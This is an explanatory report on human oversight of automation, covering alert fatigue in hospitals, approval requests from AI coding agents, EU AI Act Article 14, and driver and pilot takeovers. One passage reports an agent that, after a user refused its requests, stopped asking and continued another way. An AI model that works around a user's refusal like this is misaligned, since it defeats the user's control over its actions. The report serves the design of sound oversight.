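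Someone who dismisses nearly every alert when most are trivial may be using limited attention well, even though they will sometimes dismiss a serious one. But this habit is based on the average alert. If serious and trivial alerts look alike, the person has to read each one to tell them apart, which is the effort they were trying to avoid.

Habituation adds to the problem. People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences, even if they haven't decided to ignore it, and they can also respond less to a serious alert that looks similar.

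People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in bags. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one in a hundred did. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner, as a satisficer would if searching longer rarely helped.

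### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software checks each order against the patient's allergies and other drugs. If it finds a conflict, it interrupts the clinician, who can change the order or override the alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a retrospective study, counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Even when the recorded reaction was life-threatening, they overrode 98.5% of about 8,100 alerts.

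Clinicians also override most alerts about drug interactions. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems.

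These figures don't show that clinicians ignored the alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a justified decision, or a response to a duplicate message or a known exception. In the Saudi hospital, the two most common override reasons were that the physician would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. In these cases the alert may have worked. But a physician in a hurry may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, so a hospital has to look at what happened to the patients to know whether its alerts work.

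Clinicians do follow some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%) between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% of the warnings about patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% of the rest. Clinicians may have overridden many of the warnings because they knew about the patient's experience with the drug, although some may just have been reluctant to change a familiar prescription. The warnings were also rare, at most 612 a year, so clinicians had little chance to become habituated to them.

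Hospitals can also remove alerts. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. The researchers then removed two types of non-critical alert that had appeared about 13,000 times a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, as one would expect if physicians had been ignoring these alerts. The study had no randomised comparison, and unchanged prescribing can't show whether physicians paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

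The review of shared decision support describes an academic medical centre whose software produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted more of them. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, about 4 of the remaining 12 per admission would have been clinically significant, compared with about 4 of the original 48.

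Tiered systems interrupt clinicians only for the most serious alerts and show the others less prominently. Suppose the software in the first example rates 200 of its 5,090 alerts as severe, and 80 of these are real. If it interrupts only for those 200, 40% of interruptions will be justified, but 15 real dangers will remain among the other 4,890 alerts, which clinicians may not read. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, reports that tiering has proved feasible in single-site studies, which is weaker than evidence that it protects patients.

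### How people respond to agents' requests

Software agents can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs on the user's computer. In early 2026, it required the user to approve each action by default, but users could switch the requests off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions.

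Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's analysis. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. This explanation fits the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions, but it doesn't show that users intervene at the right moments. The Greek Courier also notes that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they get to know the product.

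Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all of the individual requests may have been harmless. To test whether people would refuse a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

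Testers refused about 17% of requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more. Habituation could explain this drop, but so could differences between testers, if those who clicked through requests fastest were also the first to reach 50.

Anthropic ran this test while preparing to replace most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also had little to lose, because the command couldn't damage their own files or projects. Willison (2026), an outside developer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but asks for more independent verification of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. The 13.6% figure is probably too low for people working on their own valuable projects, but the true figure would have to be several times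 higher for per-action approval to look like good protection.

Suppose that 1 approval request in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, that reviewers refuse 13.6% of the dangerous requests and 3% of the others, and that each decision takes five seconds. In 100,000 requests, reviewers would stop about 14 of the 100 dangerous actions and refuse about 3,000 safe ones. Reviewing them all would take about 139 hours, or about ten hours for each dangerous action stopped.

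People probably engage more with plans than with single commands because a plan concerns what they want done, which they know better than anyone. A single command may mean little to them out of context. But a user who rejects a plan may only want it revised, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangers.

### Letting users set rules in advance

Standing rules are an obvious way to reduce the number of approval requests. In August 2026, Yan tested them on 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Each person supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting emails and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions,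 buying a $25 lounge pass and deleting an old timesheet.

One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Members of a third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

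| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who approved each action, by about 20 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 8 to 32). The difference from the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when those later recruits were excluded.

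Participants decided little in advance, because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They chose it for 23 of the 35 rules on private data, although "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions there and no useful ones. They could not have known that when they set the rules. Someone who doesn't yet know what an agent will try to do has good reason to postpone the decision, but choosing "ask" means they have to make it during the task.

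Participants who had set rules approved more of the unrequested actions than the other groups did. Selection may explain part of this, because people firmly against an action could choose "never" and not see requests for it. But the 40% in the table already includes everything that the "never" rules blocked, so selection can't explain why this group blocked less overall. Perhaps having set rules made people feel that the requests had already passed some kind of check, but the experiment can't test this. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of how well a permission system protects them.

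Before the simulated day, participants said that the assistant should never take certain actions. When requests for those actions came up under an "ask" rule, they still approved 24 of the 56.

### Does frequency explain the difference?

Yan's participants blocked 60% of unrequested actions when they had to approve everything, while the testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Bad actions made up 7 of 18 requests in Yan's study. Each session in Anthropic's study had only one, in some cases after more than 50 harmless requests, so we would expect a difference in this direction from the low-prevalence effect.

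A reviewer who expects 7 requests in 18 to be bad needs evidence that favours "bad" by more than about 1.6 to 1 to think a particular request is more likely bad than good. If the reviewer expects 1 in 51 to be bad, the evidence has to favour "bad" by more than 50 to 1. But a clearly dangerous command should provide very strong evidence to anyone who reads and understands it, so Anthropic's testers probably failed mostly because they didn't read the request closely. People who seldom see a bad request have little reason to read each one closely.

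Three comparisons suggest that frequency is not the whole explanation. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before they could have tired of the requests, although other work may have already led them to expect harmless ones. In Yan's second group, seven of the ten requests were for actions the user hadn't asked for, a much higher share than in the first group, but people blocked slightly fewer of them. At the same frequency, the first group blocked 79% of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling but only 12% of calls to the airport to confirm the flight. The difference between these two rates is larger than the gap between the two studies, so the kind of action alone could explain the gap.

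The studies also differed in who took part, how long the sessions lasted, and how the requests were worded. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command. An experiment that gave the same requests to similar people and changed only the share of bad ones could show how much their frequency matters. For now, designers have reason to cut the number of harmless requests and to plainly describe each action's consequences.

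### Scheduling checks during a long task

Agents also make mistakes that waste time but aren't dangerous, such as adding the wrong item to a shopping cart. An early mistake may spoil everything after it if the user checks only at the end, but an agent saves little work if the user has to check every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate where to put the checks so that the user gets a correct result in the least expected time.

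The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. When something looked wrong at a check, the users typically went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there. The model assigns a time to each stage. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish is then

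T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm the result at step j, D the time to inspect the steps up to the first error, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step k, found by trying every possible position for the next check. The calculation works backwards from the last step, where there is always a check.

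In an example task with two steps, confirming a result takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 seconds and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. The time spent explaining corrections doesn't affect the comparison between schedules, because each error needs fixing under any schedule.

If the agent gets each step right 70% of the time and the user checks each one, the time t for a single step is 5 + 0.3 × (5 + 20 + t), because after an error the user inspects the step, waits for the agent to redo it and checks again. This gives about 17.9 seconds per step, or 36 seconds for both. If the user checks only at the end, there is a 30% chance that the first step is wrong, in which case the agent must redo both steps, and a 21% chance that only the second is wrong. The total is then

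t = 5 + 0.3 × (5 + 40 + t) + 0.21 × (10 + 20 + 17.9),

or about 41 seconds.

| Chance that the agent gets a step right | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36 s | 41 s |
| 80% | 25 s | 26 s |
| 90% | 17 s | 14 s |
| 99% | 11 s | 6 s |

As the agent becomes more reliable, the best schedule has fewer checks. Zhou and colleagues used estimates of roughly 90% accuracy per step, which came from earlier agents. Today's more accurate agents would need fewer interruptions on the same tasks.

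In a test of the model, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a check only at the end. The calculated checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The time fell by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by about 4.5% when it came late.

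The average time saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, and the comparison of times appears to use only those six. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, the agent would have completed about a third of the tasks without a mistake, and extra checks only add time to those tasks.

The model also makes strong assumptions: the result is clearly right or wrong, early errors spoil later steps, and the user is unfamiliar enough with the task to need to look through the steps in order. It also assumes that a user who checks a step always notices if it is wrong, but users in the preliminary study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. If people clicked through checks the way Anthropic's testers clicked through requests, they would miss about six in seven errors, and many of the planned checks would take time without finding anything.

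Predictable checks might still help people use the time between them. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 10 of 12 people who used agents daily said they often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, which frequently felt like wasted time. Those who turned to something else tended to lose focus. If they knew when the next check was due, they could leave without worrying that the agent was already waiting for them.

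### Choosing which actions need approval

A schedule based on time treats a wrongly deleted database like a wrongly cropped photograph, apart from how long each takes to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. A designer can estimate whether a request is worthwhile by comparing its cost with

P(action is wrong) × P(person notices) × harm.

Suppose that one deletion in 500 is a mistake that destroys eight hours of work. If people always noticed the mistake, each approval request would save 58 seconds on average, which easily justifies a ten-second interruption. If they noticed only 13.6% of the time, it would save 8 seconds, less than the interruption takes. Keeping a backup that takes a minute to restore would do more good than the request in either case.

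Practitioners already think somewhat along these lines. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who used agents in software work and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. More than half said they would never grant access to sensitive data or full control of the computer. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action, so Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether an action is reversible.

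Only 48% of respondents said they read approval requests carefully. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 34% said they skimmed requests, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Another described abandoning almost all review when work was due in three hours. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may not notice or admit how little they read, so they probably read less carefully than they reported.

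Some software uses past approvals to learn which requests it can stop making. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. A system that treats every click as a considered choice could make permanent a permission that a tired user gave out of habit. Yan proposes that the software suggest a narrow rule, such as always allowing messages to one person, and ask the user to confirm it.

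A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests while an agent was fixing a program. The agent stopped asking but continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. Agents often look for another way after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected only to one method but makes the refusal pointless if the user objected to the goal. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

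### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so an ordinary coding assistant falls outside this requirement. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseers to

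- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These obligations do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the postponement for high-risk systems as the most significant change. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, covered by other EU safety law, such as some medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design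 later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Knowing about automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. A third of the practitioners in the survey knew they had become less careful, and evidently this awareness had not prevented the decline. An overseer who knows about the bias but faces hundreds of nearly identical requests still has little reason to read the next one. Similarly, being able to override a system helps only if the overseer notices that something is wrong.

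The requirement that oversight be effective is more demanding, but Article 14 sets no measure of effectiveness. A provider could measure it by planting known errors, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the overseers catch. A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether an overseer is good at catching errors, but this test can. Planted errors also make bad cases more common, which might help overseers stay alert. The system would have to prevent planted actions from being carried out even if an overseer approved them.

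For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer helps most when the first is already fairly good. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, the two together catch 84%. If each catches 13.6%, together they catch only about 25%, and fewer still if both tend to miss the same ones.

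Stopping a system "in a safe state", as Article 14 requires, is simple for software that ranks job applications but harder for a system in the middle of a physical task, where someone may have to take over the whole job within seconds.

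## Returning control to a person

A fire commander who recognises a situation has usually seen at least part of it develop, but someone who takes over from an autonomous system often hasn't. They may have been reading while the cues built up, and may not have done the job by hand for months. The system is also most likely to hand over control when something unusual has happened, so they have fewer familiar patterns to match it to. All of this makes their quick judgements less reliable, and they can't deliberate instead when they have little time to act.

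### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied this problem in industrial plants, argues in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. One of these tasks is taking over when the automation fails, which demands more skill than the routine work the operator no longer does.

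Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process and work out what was likely to happen next and how they might have to respond. An operator who reacts to a sudden alarm has had no such preparation and must act on whatever the instruments show at that moment.

Watching the automation closely is not a realistic substitute. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster and considers more variables than a person can, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

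Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In February 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings nearly level while the aircraft slowed and the crew concentrated on the engine. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the captain had relied too heavily on the autopilot and not monitored the flight instruments properly.

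Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training. Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and doesn't estimate how much worse people perform after a period of monitoring. Researchers later tried to measure this in experiments.

### Out-of-the-loop performance

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published one of the best-known of these experiments in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, software that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The researchers compared five arrangements, in which the software did nothing, advised, acted with the person's consent, acted unless the person objected, or acted on its own. The software then failed, and participants had to decide alone.

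Endsley and Kiris found that people took longer to make their first decisions alone after full automation than after working by hand. They had noticed the relevant information about as well, but understood less of what it meant. Both effects were smaller after partial automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively following the system's solution.

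If that is right, a better display won't solve the whole problem, because people can see the information they need and still not have thought about it. The experiment used short sessions and a task with no physical danger, so it can't show what months of monitoring do to a pilot or plant operator.

### What a takeover involves

In a car that can drive itself under some conditions, a takeover has five parts, which often overlap.

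| Stage | What the driver does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees, hears or feels the request | A driver who is reading misses a light on the dashboard |
| Regaining physical control | Puts down the phone and moves hands and feet to the controls | The seat is tilted back or the driver's hands are full |
| Assessing | Looks at the road and mirrors and works out the problem | The driver misses a car alongside |
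| Deciding | Chooses whether to brake, steer or carry on | The driver brakes out of habit when only steering would help |
| Acting | Moves the controls and steadies the car | The driver turns the wheel too sharply |

Researchers usually time a takeover until the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the usual thresholds as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Other studies stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Neither measure shows whether the driver has understood what is happening on the road.

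Drivers take longer to understand the traffic around them than to brake or steer. In laboratory tests, people watched short videos of traffic and then placed the other cars from memory. Their sense of how many cars were around them improved with longer videos and levelled off at between 7 and 12 seconds. In takeover experiments, many drivers had braked or steered by then. They may have acted on the first response that came to mind, as the recognition-primed model would predict, but before they had seen enough to recognise the situation correctly.

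*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) treats the takeover as unfinished until the driver has dealt with the problem and is driving steadily again. It cites an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision. If takeovers were judged only by response time, these would have counted as complete.

### How long drivers take

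*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers with no emergency, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Twenty-six drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car asked them to take over. Drivers responded more slowly when they were reading, and their response times varied more. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and the researchers advised designers to consider the range as well as the average.

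Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined results from 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long people chose to take rather than how fast they could respond.

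A statistical model of the same data estimates the effect of changing one condition at a time. In the baseline case, the driver is doing a visual task with empty hands, hears an urgent request, and doesn't have to allow for other traffic.

| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Driver must allow for other traffic | 2.58 s |
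| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Driver has to monitor the road throughout | 1.62 s |
| Little urgency | 3.43 s |

The model multiplies these effects, so a driver holding a phone in traffic would need about 3.25 seconds to take over. Age made no consistent difference. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously and take over sooner than they need to.

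People generally took longer to resume control when they had more time to do so. They used the extra time to check mirrors or adjust their posture, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. Some experiments with short time budgets produced severe braking or steering, which suggests that a fast takeover can be a sign of danger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for a low average takeover time.

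The average response times may be too low for ordinary drivers facing their first request to take over. People responded about a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment, and most experiments tested the same people repeatedly. Researchers also left out people who never responded. The averages could also be too high, because nearly all the experiments used simulators, where drivers may feel less need to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, although these probably involved test drivers who were watching the road.

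Some cars give drivers far less warning than they need by any of these figures. In tests of two real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) found that when the systems reached their limits on difficult stretches of road, they requested a takeover only about half a second before the car left its lane. A driver watching the road might have corrected the steering before then, but one who waited for the request would almost certainly have been too late.

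### Why averages mislead

Takeover times tend to have a long tail, because nobody can respond in less than no time but some people take several times longer than most. A log-normal distribution has this shape. The logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. Suppose that half of drivers take over within 3 seconds and that the spread on the log scale is 0.6. The share who miss a time budget of B seconds is then

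P(T > B) = 1 − Φ(ln(B/3) / 0.6),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The average is about 3.6 seconds, and the 95th percentile is about 8.

| Time budget | Drivers who miss it |
|---|---|
| 3.6 s (the average) | 38% |
| 5 s | 20% |
| 8 s | 5% |
| 10 s | 2.2% |
| 15 s | 0.4% |
| 20 s | 0.08% |

An earlier review described by Zhang and colleagues concluded that 10 seconds seems adequate. In this example, though, a fleet of cars that made 10,000 requests a day would have about 220 late takeovers, or 2.2%. Making everyone faster, with a median of 2.5 seconds instead of 3, would reduce the share to 1.0%. Keeping the median at 3 seconds but narrowing the spread to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.8%. Helping the slowest drivers, for instance by banning handheld devices, can therefore do as much good as speeding up everyone.

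The example treats takeover time as fixed, but some of the slow drivers would hurry if they knew they had to, so 2.2% may be too high. The calculation also leaves out drivers who are asleep or ill, and a curve fitted to alert volunteers can't predict how many there will be. Zhang and colleagues warn for similar reasons that their analysis can't establish a safe time budget. They did find that average takeover times and their standard deviations rose together (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to lengthen the tail.

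### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in January 2021, was the first binding international rule for cars that let the driver stop watching the road. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and it first limited them to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

When such a system can't continue, the regulation sets out what must happen:

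1. The car issues a transition demand, its term for a request to take over, and keeps driving.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, the demand becomes more insistent within four seconds and includes a physical signal such as vibration.
3. If there is still no response, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

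The system must issue the takeover demand for a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, early enough for the car to stop beforehand if nobody takes over. In a severe failure, it can start the stopping manoeuvre at once. The system must also brake or swerve to avoid an imminent collision while it waits for the driver.

In the log-normal example, the system would still be controlling the car and starting to slow it down for the 2.2% of drivers who miss the ten-second limit. Stopping from 130 km/h at the maximum normal braking rate takes another nine seconds. About 1 driver in 1,000 would still not have responded after those 19 seconds, and the car would then be standing still with its hazard lights on. That may be dangerous on a motorway, but much less so than driving on without control.

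The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. If the driver takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand, the system may switch off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. Gaze direction can show that a driver is looking at the road, but not that they have understood what they see.

A separate regulation, No. 171, has applied since September 2024 to assistance systems that the driver must keep supervising. UN regulators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems and plan to adopt it in June 2026. It covers cars with and without a person available to take over, and relies on tests, reports from cars in use, and the manufacturer's safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe).

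### Air France 447

Unlike a car, an aircraft cannot stop while its crew works out what is wrong. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the tubes used to measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The aircraft also switched to a control mode without its usual protection against stalling, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

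The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, concluded in its 2012 final report that the airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and that holding a suitable pitch and thrust would have kept the aircraft safe in the meantime. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

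The pilots regained physical control almost at once but failed to assess the situation. They had not trained to fly manually or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude, so they had little relevant experience. The cockpit displayed the consequences of the fault, such as the autopilot disconnection, but no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The BEA also thought that the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's control movements, may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

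The stall warning became misleading. Its designers had made it stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the sensors that measure the wing's angle are unreliable at such speeds. Late in the descent, it therefore fell silent while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. Someone relying on the aircraft's responses could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

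The BEA also attributed the accident partly to the crew's surprise and the breakdown in their cooperation. Its recommendations included more training in manual flight at high altitude, changes to the logic of the flight director and stall warning, and a study of whether to show pilots the wing's angle to the air directly. Training would give crews the experience they lacked, while the display changes would also help a well-trained crew that had lost track of events.

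### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to take control from software that did not alert them to take over. The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used only one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals.

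Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. On the Lion Air flight, the captain countered the software more than 20 times with the switches on the control column, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections and couldn't hold the nose up. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

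Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it. According to the final report of a US House committee in 2020, the assumed response time in federal guidance was four seconds. The report also described a Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. MCAS could move the tail by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so a pilot would have had to correct about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 after ten.

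In a 2019 report on these assumptions, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. In both accidents, the failure also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and produced alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots therefore had to work out the cause amid several alarms, while the pilots in the tests had only one symptom. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider how the full set of alerts a failure can produce would affect pilots' responses.

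The Indonesian investigators also listed the assumption about pilots' responses among the causes of the Lion Air crash, along with dependence on a single sensor and lack of information about MCAS. The role of the Ethiopian crew is more disputed. They switched off the motor as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel. When they restored the power, MCAS acted again. Ethiopia's final report attributed the accident to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the existing procedures properly.

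Even if the NTSB is right, a design that depends on the crew's response has to allow for crews who respond late or imperfectly. If pilots' response times were spread like those in the driving example, about a third would take longer than four seconds. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event, and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. These changes made emergencies less frequent and gave pilots more time to respond, which may protect passengers more reliably than telling pilots to be quicker.

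### Earlier and more informative warnings

The most obvious remedy is to warn people sooner. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who gets a request long before anything is visible may take it for a false alarm. This pattern comes from a qualitative comparison of studies, so designers can't use it to determine the best time budget.

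Warning in stages can reduce this conflict. A car approaching roadworks could first tell the driver to expect a takeover in a minute, and make the request later. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues examined, drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second sooner, although this estimate comes from at most five studies. The first stage also gives the driver time to put things down and look around, which might improve the takeover even if it doesn't make the response faster.

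*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) used a more elaborate sequence for drivers who had been allowed to sleep in a simulator. The car raised the seat, displayed a takeover request, and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five. The car then came to a stop. The seat and the tones help with the first two stages of a takeover, but the driver still has to assess the road.

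A warning can help a person assess a situation by giving its cause and showing how it has been changing. A driver warned that "lane markings end in 300 metres" knows where to look, whereas a chime would only alert them that something is wrong. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor the variables they control for unusual movements and make their failures obvious. On the China Airlines 747, such monitoring might have alerted the crew that the autopilot was using more and more control to keep the wings level.

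Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over no faster when the request indicated the direction of the hazard. They point out that this information might still improve what the driver does next. Designers should therefore judge an explanation by whether drivers choose the right action, and keep it short enough to take in while looking at the road.

### Keeping people involved

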